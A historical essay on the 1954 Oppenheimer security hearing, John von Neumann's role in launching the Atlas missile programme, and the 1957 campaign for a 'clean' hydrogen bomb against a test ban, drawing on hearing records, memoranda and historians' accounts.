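Oppenheimer had little formal influence left by the time of the 1954 hearing. Nichols counted only six days on which the AEC had consulted him since he left the GAC in 1952. Campbell, one of the commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer, found it "compelling" that the programme could do without him (*Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, 1954). Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire in June 1954, but Strauss declined to let the question of his clearance lapse with it, according to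 The New York Review of Books. The AEC announced its ruling on 29 June, about a day before the clearance would have expired.

Still, the ruling limited Oppenheimer's future influence more than letting his contract expire would have. He had chaired a State Department panel that urged the government to be more candid with the public about the arms race, and Eisenhower, who read its report within a month of taking office, was at first very impressed by it. If his contract had simply expired, another agency or another president could still have consulted him, but they could hardly do so after the AEC had formally found him unfit to know its secrets.

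### The charge about the hydrogen bomb

Most of the charges concerned the years from 1938 to 1943, when Oppenheimer gave money through the Communist Party and had Communist friends, relatives and students. The last charge was about his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Nichols accused him of opposing it on moral grounds and of arguing that it was not feasible, that the country lacked the people and facilities for it, and that it was politically undesirable. A GAC member could properly have made any of these arguments in 1949. Nichols also accused him of misconduct, saying that he had kept opposing the project after Truman's decision, circulated the GAC's reports at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against it, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it.

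A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The board found no evidence of disloyalty and credited Oppenheimer with unusual discretion about secrets. It also found that he had neither openly opposed the hydrogen bomb project nor refused to cooperate with it after Truman decided to pursue it.

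Gray and Morgan nevertheless held Oppenheimer's lack of support for the hydrogen bomb against him. The board found that the project would have gone ahead more vigorously if he had backed it enthusiastically, and the two men concluded that his lack of enthusiasm had affected the country's security, whatever his motives. In a passage that Time's *The Atom* quoted, they worried that he had used his "highly persuasive influence" on questions that were not purely technical, and for purposes not necessarily related to "the strongest offensive military interests of the country". This is the best evidence that his advice counted against him, because they judged it by whether it served offensive strength.

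They recommended against restoring his clearance. Evans dissented and wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the hydrogen bomb.

### What the scientists told the board

Thirty-two of the forty witnesses appeared for Oppenheimer and eight, including Teller, for the AEC. Teller said he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal. Asked whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, he answered that he had often found Oppenheimer's actions "confused and complicated" and would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

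Gray then asked Teller directly whether granting Oppenheimer clearance would endanger the country. Teller saw no reason to deny it on grounds of intent. But if the question was about wisdom and judgment since 1945, he said, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance". Teller was objecting to Oppenheimer's advice, since nobody had suggested that poor judgment about weapons policy made Oppenheimer likely to reveal a secret. Teller later told Web of Stories that he regretted his answer, though he did not think he could have said less under oath. He remembered Oppenheimer's lawyer pressing him for it, but the transcript shows that Gray asked the question.

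An attack of colitis kept Lawrence from testifying, but he had already told the AEC's side in interviews that Oppenheimer "should never again have anything to do with the forming of policy". This was again an objection to Oppenheimer's influence rather than a fear of leaks. According to the American Institute of Physics, Lawrence's position and the testimony of Teller and others helped convince the AEC. But Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*, sees no evidence that Teller moved the board or the commissioners in a direction they were not already taking, and notes that Teller's testimony filled 18 of the transcript's 992 pages. Wellerstein thinks Oppenheimer's own testimony, which ran to about 230 pages, did him far more harm because he admitted lying to security officers and contradicted himself.

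Rabi testified for Oppenheimer and told the board that the AEC should never have suspended his clearance, since Oppenheimer was only a consultant and the agency could stop asking for his advice if it did not want it. He reminded the board that Oppenheimer had given the country a whole series of atomic bombs, and asked whether it wanted "mermaids" as well. Von Neumann had favoured the hydrogen bomb and disagreed with the GAC in 1949, but he too defended Oppenheimer's loyalty and integrity.

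### How the commissioners reasoned

Scientists protested when the board's findings became public, and Nichols changed the argument before the case reached the commissioners. He wrote that he did not question any of Oppenheimer's honest opinions, and that he had considered the hydrogen bomb testimony only for what it showed about Oppenheimer's truthfulness. But in assessing Oppenheimer's usefulness, Nichols wrote that the physicist had lost "scientific objectivity", probably by turning to political matters. Part of the objection to Oppenheimer's advice therefore remained in the case Nichols sent to the commissioners.

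The commissioners voted four to one against Oppenheimer. In a joint opinion, Strauss, Campbell and Eugene Zuckert attached no importance to his views in the 1949 debate but found "fundamental defects" in his character (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). Their main example was his account of an approach by Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In 1943 Oppenheimer told an army security officer that there had been three attempts to get atomic information for the Soviet Union, and for months he refused to name the go-between. He later said that Chevalier had made the only approach, that he had refused it, and that the rest of his story was a "tissue of lies". The commissioners argued that he had committed either a crime in 1943 or perjury in 1954. They also objected that he was still seeing Chevalier, whom he had visited in Paris in December 1953.

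The commissioners also accused Oppenheimer of deception over the hydrogen bomb. He had testified that the GAC was "surprisingly unanimous" in 1949, but his report had not mentioned Seaborg's letter, which leaned toward developing the bomb. Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners, thought the accusation made little sense, because Oppenheimer had left the letter in files he handed over to the AEC, and Seaborg had raised no objection when the GAC reviewed its report that December.

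Thomas Murray voted with the majority but gave his own reasons. Although he had sought out Lawrence to lead a second laboratory, he did not hold Oppenheimer's advice against him. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, wrote that Oppenheimer's judgment had been wrong but that errors of judgment were no ground for denying clearance. He argued that a government could command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. He then defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules and found Oppenheimer disloyal because of the people he had associated with, a harsher conclusion than anyone else in the majority had reached.

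Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, thought the only question that mattered was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had watched him for much of eleven years, with "enthusiastic amateur help from powerful personal enemies", and had found no sign that he had ever done so. Smyth called Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier inexcusable, but he saw nothing like it in the years since and found the rest of the evidence thin.

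### What happened to the witnesses

Teller's testimony hurt his standing among physicists, many of whom thought he had turned on a former friend over a difference of opinion. Wellerstein considers the criticism overdone but thinks the hearing confirmed Teller's reputation as one of the "bad guys" of the atomic age. His standing with the government did not suffer. He briefed the GAC that July and was Livermore's director within four years.

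Rabi and von Neumann also kept their places. Rabi chaired the same July meeting, weeks after the AEC had rejected his view of Oppenheimer. Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954) reported that on 23 October the White House announced von Neumann's appointment to the AEC seat that Zuckert had left. The chemist Willard Libby had already taken Smyth's seat. Libby and von Neumann had both served with Oppenheimer on the GAC. An adviser could therefore defend Oppenheimer in 1954 and still rise, at least if he had favoured the hydrogen bomb.

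### Punished dissent or a special case

Punishment for dissent does not easily explain the hearing or its delay. Rabi also signed the minority annex against the Super, yet he succeeded Oppenheimer as GAC chairman. None of the other members who signed the 1949 report faced a security hearing over it. According to the 1954 essay *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman a few months after Truman's decision, but he stayed on for two more years.

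Oppenheimer's associations do not explain the outcome by themselves either. The AEC had cleared him in 1947, when the government already knew of his prewar Communist connections. Teller, by comparison, wrote to Bradbury at Los Alamos in 1948 that he had known two people he believed were Communists, and that he did not want to have to avoid anyone for that reason alone. Bradbury told him this would not be a problem, although the FBI would like the names. Oppenheimer's connections were much closer and he had lied about one of them, so the two cases are far from equal. But Teller's case shows that officials could overlook a Communist acquaintance in a scientist they wanted.

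By 1953 the clearance standard was stricter than in 1947, Oppenheimer had seen Chevalier again, and Senator Joseph McCarthy might have attacked Eisenhower for protecting him. The AEC's chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer was connected with the programme. Part of Strauss's hostility was personal. In 1949 Oppenheimer had ridiculed his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes, telling Congress that the isotopes were less important than electronic devices but more important than vitamins. Strauss responded with a look of hatred, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

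Most of Oppenheimer's enemies had first opposed him on policy. Strauss and Borden had been early advocates of the Super, and in 1952 Borden had commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb programme that named Oppenheimer as a main cause of delay. The Air Force resented his support for battlefield weapons and air defence. Personal enmity is therefore compatible with the view that the government punished dissent. The most plausible account is that powerful people wanted to remove him because of his advice, and used his past and his lies to do it. Rabi had offended some of the same people, but they had no comparable file on him.

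A single case could still have frightened other advisers. In a statement printed by the American Institute of Physics in 1954, the council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who had to fear for his position if his recommendations became unpopular might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". This effect is difficult to measure because advice that people decided not to give leaves few records. The GAC's members still bluntly criticised Livermore and Teller's giant bomb in July 1954, but they did so in a closed meeting, and nobody in the government had asked for the weapon.

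### The 2022 order

On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated, or cancelled, the AEC's decision. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she called the process flawed and said it had violated the AEC's own regulations. In her order she added that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding".

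Strauss chose the board's members himself. Before the hearing began, the board spent a week reviewing the secret files with the AEC's trial lawyer, without Oppenheimer or his lawyers. The FBI wiretapped those lawyers and passed the results to Strauss, who was also to be one of the final judges. The AEC's lawyer got his security clearance in eight days. Oppenheimer's lawyers had none and could not see classified documents, some of which the AEC declassified in the middle of a cross-examination and used against him. Their lack of clearance was partly their own choice, because his lead counsel, Lloyd Garrison, decided in early February not to ask for it and changed his mind only in late March, too late for an ordinary background check.

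Granholm did not rule on the merits of the case, so her order does not settle whether Oppenheimer lost his clearance for his advice or his conduct. It also could not restore his influence, because he had died in 1967.

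## John von Neumann, the missile programme and the AEC, 1953 to 1957

The White House named von Neumann to the AEC in October 1954, even though he had defended Oppenheimer that year. In February 1954 a committee he chaired had urged the Air Force to speed up work on an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the Air Force agreed within six weeks. General Bernard Schriever ran the resulting programme and, in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program* (1957), called it the largest military development programme the nation had ever undertaken in peacetime.

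An intercontinental ballistic missile fires its rocket engines for the first few minutes, coasts above the atmosphere and falls on a target about 5,000 miles away. In 1953 the Air Force had a design for one, called Atlas, but was in no hurry to build it.

### The missile before the hydrogen bomb

The Air Force had cancelled its first long-range rocket project in 1948. The contractor, Convair, kept working with its own money, and in January 1951 the Air Force hired it to study a new missile. According to the official Air Force history (Neufeld 1990), the missile had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles with a "circular error probable" of 1,500 feet. This meant that half of all missiles fired should land within 1,500 feet of the target, or about 1/20,000 of the distance flown.

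Weight was as serious a problem as accuracy. A rocket's range depends on the speed it reaches, and for engines of a given quality that speed depends on the ratio of its weight at launch to its weight when the fuel runs out. Each extra pound of warhead therefore needs many more pounds of fuel, tank and engine. Schriever later told Congress that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. With an 8,000-pound warhead, that is 125 pounds of missile per pound of warhead.

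The Air Force's missile specialists wanted to develop the Atlas missile faster. The Air Staff, the headquarters officers who controlled the money, refused in 1951 and 1952, partly because they did not expect a usable Atlas for another ten years.

### Gardner's committee

The first hydrogen bomb, tested in November 1952, weighed 82 tons, which was too heavy for a missile. But in March 1953 Teller and von Neumann told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 designers could make a one-megaton hydrogen bomb weighing less than a ton. According to Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, a megaton was fifty times the yield of the fission warhead originally intended for Atlas. Schriever, then a colonel, had come to the meeting to talk about a bomber. He saw what the forecast meant for missiles, and in May he went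 to Princeton to check it with von Neumann. Trevor Gardner made the same trip twelve days later.

Gardner, the new special assistant for research and development to the secretary of the Air Force, was 37 and had run his own electronics company. Neufeld quotes one description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant" and a kinder one from General Doolittle, who called him a "sparkplug". Gardner needed little persuading, since he had warned of Soviet ballistic missiles in a magazine article that March.

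Gardner and Schriever looked for confirmation from the Scientific Advisory Board's nuclear weapons panel, which met between June and October 1953 and supported the forecast. This confirmation was weaker than it seemed, because von Neumann chaired the panel.

Gardner then proposed a full review of long-range missiles. The Air Staff wanted the Scientific Advisory Board to conduct it, but Gardner got permission for an independent group. The Strategic Missiles Evaluation Committee, code-named Teapot, began work in October 1953 with eleven members and von Neumann as chairman. The members included the Caltech aerodynamicist Clark Millikan, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner of MIT. Kistiakowsky and Wiesner later became presidential science advisers and argued for restraint.

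Two other members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, had just left Hughes Aircraft to start a company, which Gardner hired as the committee's technical staff. He had considered RAND, MIT and Caltech but thought them too close to the Air Force. He later recalled choosing most of the other members hoping they could influence officers and officials who doubted the missile.

### What the committee reported

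The committee divided into three groups. Millikan's group studied Snark, a jet-powered winged missile, and a group under Lawrence Hyland of Bendix Aviation studied Navaho, a faster winged missile launched by a rocket. Von Neumann's group studied Atlas. Hyland remembered that after the first two groups reported, von Neumann summed up and persuaded the members that Atlas was likely to be the most successful.

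The report went to Gardner on 10 February 1954. It said that the warhead might now weigh only 1,500 pounds, and that the Air Force could relax its accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to "at least two, and probably three, nautical miles".

The argument for relaxing the accuracy rests on the same cube-root rule for blast that applied to the Super in 1949. Two bombs of yields *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ do the same damage at distances *R*₁ and *R*₂ that satisfy

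*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*Y*₂ / *Y*₁)^(1/3)

The cube root of ten is about 2.15, so a missile with ten times the yield can miss by 2.15 times as much and still do the same damage to its target. The table applies this rule to the old requirement of 1,500 feet.

| Increase in yield | Increase in tolerable miss | New miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.15 times | 3,200 feet (0.5 nautical miles) |
| 50 times | 3.7 times | 5,500 feet (0.9 nautical miles) |
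| about 530 times | 8.1 times | 2 nautical miles |
| about 1,800 times | 12.2 times | 3 nautical miles |

The fiftyfold increase that von Neumann and Teller had forecast therefore justified a miss of a little under one nautical mile, but the committee accepted two or three. It must also have accepted a lower standard of damage, or decided that the old requirement had been too strict.

The old requirement probably was too strict if the target was a city. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed most buildings within about a mile. A one-megaton warhead has about 70 times the yield, and the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of yield, so it would do similar damage out to about four miles. A missile that missed by the committee's largest figure, three nautical miles (about 3.5 ordinary miles), would still have wrecked the area it was aimed at. Time's *Missiles Away* went further and said five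 miles would be good enough, since the warhead would "blot out a large city" from outside the city limits and its fallout would kill people far downwind.

Accuracy still mattered for other targets. Nine days before the report, the RAND analysts Wohlstetter and Hoffman finished *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), a paper on protecting American bombers from intercontinental missiles. Its subtitle referred to "the Need by Both Sides for Accurate Bomb Delivery", particularly for big bombs. Under the cube-root rule, halving the miss distance helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight, which is one reason to want accuracy even with a large warhead.

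Atlas did not end up needing the looser accuracy requirement. When the Air Force tested the first operational version in 1959, it landed considerably closer to its target than the one nautical mile that the designers by then expected. But nobody could have promised this in 1954, and the looser requirement let the Air Force start work without waiting for a guidance system that did not yet exist.

The lighter warhead had a more lasting effect on the design. A parallel RAND study by the physicist Bruno Augenstein estimated that cutting the warhead from 3,000 pounds, the figure then in use, to 1,500 would make the missile 40 per cent smaller. The Atlas the Air Force eventually flew weighed about 250,000 pounds and had three engines.

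The smaller warhead also made re-entry easier, but did not solve the problem by itself. Sharp-nosed warheads absorbed so much heat falling back into the atmosphere that they melted. In 1952 Julian Allen, an engineer at a government aeronautics laboratory in California, had worked out that a blunt nose would push a shock wave ahead of it, which would carry much of the heat away. Von Neumann and the bomb designers had no part in this discovery, but Augenstein used it in his study.

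The committee thought an operational missile was possible within six to eight years, if the Air Force reorganised the work. It praised Convair but wanted a new management agency above it. It favoured keeping Snark in a simplified form, and Navaho mainly for its rocket engine.

### The Soviet argument

The report's main justification for going ahead was the possibility of a Soviet lead. The members wrote that the available intelligence did not allow a positive estimate of Soviet progress, but that a lead "certainly cannot be ruled out". Von Neumann wanted stronger language, and when the other members would not accept it, he added a personal statement of his "grave concern".

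The Soviet government approved its intercontinental missile, the R-7, on 20 May 1954, two months after the Air Force's decision on Atlas, so the committee had no approved Soviet programme to detect in February. But Soviet designers had been studying the idea, and the R-7 flew in 1957 at about the same time as Atlas, so it was reasonable to worry about a Soviet lead. The committee's caution is also some evidence that it did not simply sign what its chairman gave it.

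### From the report to the highest priority

Some officials were discussing how to carry out the recommendations before Gardner formally received them. On 2 February Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development, wrote about what was probably a draft of the report. He agreed that implementing it would be "tough going" but said the report made clear the need for a broad reorientation.

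Within days of receiving the report, Gardner had a plan to spend $1.5 billion on Atlas over five years. On 1 March the United States successfully tested a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, which did not need the heavy refrigeration of the 1952 device. The Air Force's top commanders endorsed the plan that month, partly because they feared that the Army would get the missile if they refused. On 19 March the secretary of the Air Force ordered the service to proceed.

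The Air Force gave Atlas its highest development priority on 14 May 1954. In September 1955, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, Eisenhower and the National Security Council gave Atlas the highest research priority in the country and ruled that only the president could change that priority. That autumn the Defense Department cut the number of authorities that reviewed the programme from 42 to ten.

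Beyond Atlas, a light warhead also made missiles with a range of up to 1,500 miles much more valuable, and Time reported that the expected Soviet missiles gave new urgency to American work on defences. By then the secretary of defense was asking for a billion dollars for missiles. Kistiakowsky, then chair of a government panel on ballistic missiles, wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* that technical progress had been faster than anyone anticipated in 1953 and 1954.

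Ramo and Wooldridge benefited from a recommendation they had helped make. The committee had asked for a new body to manage the missile's development, and in January 1955 the Air Force completed a contract that gave their company technical direction of the programme. Aircraft manufacturers complained bitterly. The Air Force tried to limit the conflict of interest by barring the company from making missile parts without special permission. Schriever defended the arrangement and accused the manufacturers of wanting to escape strong Air Force control. Both sides had money at stake, so neither is a reliable source on whether the new management was necessary.

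### Von Neumann's seat on the AEC

By the time of the report, von Neumann advised almost every part of the nuclear weapons system. He had been a consultant to Los Alamos since 1943. He sat on the GAC and the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, and he chaired the board's nuclear weapons panel and the missile committee. An argument he made in one place could therefore reappear as a finding in another.

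His advice usually favoured more powerful weapons, and he did not want missiles to replace bombers. In late 1953, while his missile committee was considering light warheads, he told the GAC that Strategic Air Command wanted the largest possible explosion and could deliver it with its big aircraft. He proposed developing a bomb weighing about 50,000 pounds with the highest yield designers could achieve. Rabi was less enthusiastic and pointed out that such a weapon would be difficult to handle.

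As a commissioner, von Neumann helped to direct the agency that would make the missile's warheads, so he was now partly responsible for making them as light as he had forecast. He took his seat in March 1955, learned that summer that he had cancer, and died on 8 February 1957, four months before the first Atlas launch.

Von Neumann's highest office was AEC commissioner, but his clearest effect on a decision came earlier, when he was a part-time adviser with no power to give orders. His standing as one of the world's most distinguished mathematicians and his eleven years of advising the weapons programme would have been reason enough to appoint him to the AEC, so the seat was not necessarily a reward for the missile report, which came eight months before the appointment.

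### Did von Neumann change the decision?

There is good evidence that Gardner knew what answer he would get from the review. He had argued for a larger missile programme before he met von Neumann, and had heard von Neumann's forecast five months before making him chairman. He kept the review away from the Air Staff's preferred board and picked members who could influence sceptics. Neil Sheehan, Schriever's biographer, thought Gardner essentially wanted these eminent scientists to confirm that the missile was technically feasible. They did, and Sheehan thought they gave Gardner much more than that.

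But this describes the committee better than it does von Neumann's whole part in the decision. The forecast of March 1953 came before the committee, and Gardner did not commission it. It changed what Schriever was working on and gave Gardner an argument he had lacked. Gainor calls von Neumann the most important scientific figure in winning support for Atlas, and gives more weight to his persuading Gardner and Schriever than to his chairing the committee. This seems right, because von Neumann first persuaded the men who wanted a missile, who then used his reputation to persuade everyone else.

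Augenstein's RAND study suggests that a competent physicist could reach much the same answer as von Neumann without being chosen by Gardner. Augenstein finished it in November 1953 and published it two days before the Teapot report. He too wanted a 1,500-pound warhead, though Gainor says he relaxed the accuracy requirement only to 3,000 feet. He concluded that no technical obstacle then in sight would prevent the missile, and that the Air Force could have it before 1960, five years earlier than planned. However, the two studies were not fully independent. The Air Force funded both, both relied on the same expected progress in bomb design, and Augenstein briefed von Neumann's committee in December.

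The Soviet decision is better evidence that the missile did not depend on one adviser. Soviet leaders also showed little interest in intercontinental missiles until 1953, when they saw what a hydrogen bomb could do. They asked the physicist Andrei Sakharov how much future bombs would weigh, and he estimated five or six tons from a design that later failed. The rocket's designers had to abandon a plan for a three-ton warhead and make the R-7 much larger, whereas von Neumann's forecast made the American missile smaller. Both governments wanted the missile once it could carry a hydrogen bomb, and a scientist's estimate affected its size.

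Historians disagree about what delayed the American missile programme. Edmund Beard blamed the Air Force's attachment to bombers and credited the change of administration in 1953 with ending the delay. He argued that light fission warheads had looked feasible since 1948, and that the Air Staff found other objections when light hydrogen bombs arrived. Air & Space Forces Magazine also attributed the delay to management rather than technology. Gainor answers that fission warheads were too weak to make up for the poor accuracy of missiles at the time, and that nobody had a workable design for the hydrogen bomb before 1951. He thinks Atlas could have started without the new administration, but could not have started in the mid-1950s without the hydrogen bomb.

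Gainor has the better explanation for the years before 1952. A million-pound missile with a fission warhead and a guidance system that nobody could build was a poor purchase, and officers had good reason to reject it whether or not they preferred aircraft. His argument is weaker for the sixteen months between the first hydrogen bomb test and the Air Force's approval of Atlas, when the Air Staff was still resisting. Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, expected Atlas to fail even after the decision. The hydrogen bomb made an intercontinental missile likely sooner or later, but von Neumann's advice during those months probably helped the United States begin it a year or more earlier than the Air Staff would have done by itself.

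The government was divided over the missile, so von Neumann's success cannot be explained simply as a reward for telling it what it already wanted. Gardner and Schriever wanted the missile, but the Air Staff and LeMay did not, and the Army was a rival customer. Von Neumann's advice served Gardner and Schriever's side, which had the authority to appoint a committee. Scientists could also agree with him without wanting more weapons in general, since Kistiakowsky and Wiesner served on the same committee and later worked to limit nuclear testing.

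## The clean bomb and the fight against a test ban, 1956 to 1958

By 1956 the United States had hydrogen bombs and was building missiles to carry them, and public debate had turned to whether it should keep testing the bombs. Much of the support for banning nuclear tests, either everywhere or only in some places, came from fear of fallout, the radioactive material that an explosion spreads. Strauss, Teller and Lawrence replied that if the government let testing continue, the laboratories could get rid of most of the fallout by developing a "clean bomb", which would draw little of its energy from fission.

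### Fallout and the fission fraction

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, the pieces are usually radioactive, and some, such as strontium-90, stay dangerous for decades. Fusion mostly leaves helium, which is harmless, and loose neutrons. But every hydrogen bomb still had a fission bomb to ignite it, and many, like the Polaris warhead, got more fission energy from a uranium casing. The share of a bomb's energy that comes from fission is its fission fraction. The amount of radioactive debris is roughly proportional to the fission yield:

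fission yield = total yield × fission fraction

A one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) bomb that gets 50 per cent of its energy from fission has a fission yield of 500 kilotons. If it gets only 5 per cent from fission, the fission yield is 50 kilotons. Splitting about 57 grams of uranium or plutonium releases one kiloton, so the first bomb scatters about 28 kilograms of fission products and the second about 2.8 kilograms. The second bomb still produces more than three times as much as the Hiroshima bomb did.

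A bomb with a low percentage of fission can still have a large fission yield. A ten-megaton bomb that is 5 per cent fission has a fission yield of 500 kilotons, the same as the "dirty" one-megaton bomb.

Local fallout also depends on the height of the explosion. A bomb that goes off on the ground sucks up soil, which becomes radioactive dust and falls within hours on the land downwind. Time's *Science Measured Fall Out* explained that the large bombs of the 1956 Pacific tests, which exploded high above the surface, picked up little soil. Most of their debris went into the stratosphere as very fine particles, which came down slowly over a wide area. A test could therefore produce little local fallout even if the bomb was no cleaner.

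### What a clean bomb cost

The simplest way to lower the fission fraction is to replace the uranium casing with a metal that does not split, such as lead, which weighs about as much but adds no energy. Herbert York, Livermore's director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb, according to the notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. A 1954 Los Alamos study estimated that clean versions of one hydrogen bomb would lose 66 to 75 per cent of their yield. The two estimates roughly agree, since a bomb that keeps a third or a quarter of its yield would have to be about three or four times as heavy to make up the loss.

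Because blast area grows with the two-thirds power of yield, losing that much yield would cut the area one bomb could destroy to between 40 and 48 per cent of the original. This might be acceptable for a large bomber, but it was a much bigger problem for a missile. At York's ratio, a clean version of the 600-pound Polaris warhead would have weighed 1,800 to 3,000 pounds and needed a different missile. Of two clean designs, Livermore's Zuni weighed six tons and Los Alamos's Navaho weighed more than eight.

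Neutrons also limited how clean a bomb could be, because those that escape make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive, however little fission there was. Designers considered absorbing them inside the bomb with boron-10, but boron captures slow neutrons much better than fast ones, so the bomb would also need a hydrogen-rich plastic to slow them. One Livermore designer told Herken that the plastic would produce radioactive carbon in the explosion, "so you're back where you started from".

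Hans Bethe reached a similar conclusion when he wrote to James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser in late 1957. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, he saw no practical interest in reducing the fission fraction below 1 per cent, mainly because neutrons would make the ground radioactive anyway. He also reported that Livermore's Harold Brown, whom Teller considered the most competent person on clean weapons, was very sceptical about a completely clean weapon.

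So a much cleaner bomb was possible, at a high price in weight, but an absolutely clean one was doubtful.

### How the idea reached the White House

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) first had to decide whether it could discuss the clean bomb in public. Eisenhower had said that weapons with less fallout were one aim of Redwing, the 1956 Pacific test series, and the commissioners expected reporters to ask him about progress. In a recorded AEC discussion, Willard Libby thought such questions would oblige the commission to declassify the clean bomb in principle. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, preferred a considered statement to leaving the president to answer by himself. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles also thought some statement was urgent. Strauss gave the first public hint that July.

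That autumn Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's opponent in the presidential election, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower answered that testing at the current rate did not endanger health, and he won easily. But pressure to stop testing grew in 1957. Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary, appealed for an end to testing in April, and the chemist Linus Pauling published a petition against it in June. Harold Stassen, the US representative on a United Nations subcommittee that had been discussing disarmament in London since March, was pushing for a temporary suspension of tests.

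Opposition also came from within the weapons establishment. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who had recruited Lawrence for Livermore, argued in *Life* magazine for a ban on testing multi-megaton bombs, although he wanted faster testing of small ones. He wanted to reduce the harm done by huge weapons by limiting their size. Three weeks later, Henry Luce, the magazine's publisher and a friend of Strauss, wrote to Strauss to apologise for the article.

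Eisenhower had doubts about how much more weapons work the country needed. On 15 May 1957 he asked Strauss whether the AEC had reached the stage of "overrefining" its weapons, according to the *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957). He still approved the AEC's programme for the coming year.

The Joint Committee helped Teller and Lawrence, as it had in 1949. Senator Henry Jackson, who headed its subcommittee on nuclear weapons, visited Livermore and was impressed by what he heard. He described a gleam in the scientists' eyes at the thought of making bombs "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, the head of Livermore's theoretical division, then testified before the committee. By 20 June, Sterling Cole, a committee member, had alerted Strauss to the testimony and a planned visit to the president.

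### The meeting of 24 June 1957

Strauss brought the three physicists to the White House on the morning of 24 June, and they spent about 45 minutes with Eisenhower, Time reported. They said Livermore now knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, and that more development would make the fallout "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take four or five more years of testing, according to *Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter by the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured a test ban. The State Department's *Index* to its published record suggests that Linus Pauling also came up.

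Towards the end Eisenhower suggested that the United States might want to share the technique with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviets. The humanitarian case for the clean bomb supported sharing it, because American clean bombs would spare civilians in the Soviet Union and downwind of it, but Americans would be spared only if Soviet bombs were clean too. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked Andrew Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary, to tell Eisenhower that sharing would not be a good idea. Teller had an ordinary reason to object, since explaining how to make a clean bomb might help the Soviets with bomb design in general. But not sharing the technique also meant that Americans would get much less of the protection he was offering.

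Strauss had some reason to be cautious about the claims, because earlier that month the AEC's staff had passed on a warning from Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos that making bombs cleaner would inevitably reduce their yield. According to Herken, Strauss ignored the warning.

Dulles also heard the scientists' appeal but was not persuaded. Afterwards he wrote to Eisenhower to urge him not to reverse his position on a test ban.

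### What changed after the meeting

Eisenhower's public language changed at once. At his press conference on 26 June he predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with no fallout to injure "any innocent bystanders". The scientists had claimed a little less at their own press conference after the White House visit, describing weapons that were 96 per cent "pure". On 3 July Eisenhower said he would invite other countries to watch a test of a weapon with reduced fallout.

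Eisenhower probably did not fully understand the claim he was repeating. The notes of the *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) of 17 July record that he telephoned Strauss that day to ask what "96% clean" meant, and learned that the percentage was a comparison with the yield. At the same briefing Sherman Adams, his chief of staff, said the public had taken up the idea of a clean bomb amazingly quickly.

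Eisenhower's policy changed much less. At the 26 June press conference he also said that, despite some qualms, he would still try to negotiate a test ban with strict conditions, even though it might slow work on the clean bomb. The AEC had argued that any suspension of testing should last no more than 12 months, partly because a longer one might damage the laboratories. Strauss (1957), in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, wrote that on 9 August Eisenhower thought him "unduly pessimistic" about this and wanted 24 months. Eisenhower added that there had been enough "public policy making by scientists". The remark could have been aimed at Pauling as well as at Teller, but Eisenhower made it while overruling an argument on behalf of the weapons laboratories. Strauss had no obvious reason to invent this account, since it shows Eisenhower rejecting his advice.

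In the same meeting Eisenhower approved Hardtack, the large Pacific test series planned for 1958, though he asked Strauss to reduce the number of shots. He wanted the State Department to say that the country would keep testing during the 12 months or more it would take to ratify an agreement. Testing and negotiating could therefore continue together, at least for a while, so his approval was not quite a concession to the clean bomb's supporters.

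Offering the longer suspension also carried little risk, because the Soviets would not accept the other terms, as Dulles told Strauss. At the London talks the Western governments agreed in principle to a two-year suspension, but only if both sides stopped producing material for weapons and accepted inspection. The Soviets refused to halt production. The talks ended on 5 September after 71 sessions. The Federation of American Scientists listed several possible reasons why the Soviet position had hardened in August, including the recent power struggle in Moscow and the first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental missile, but it did not list the clean bomb.

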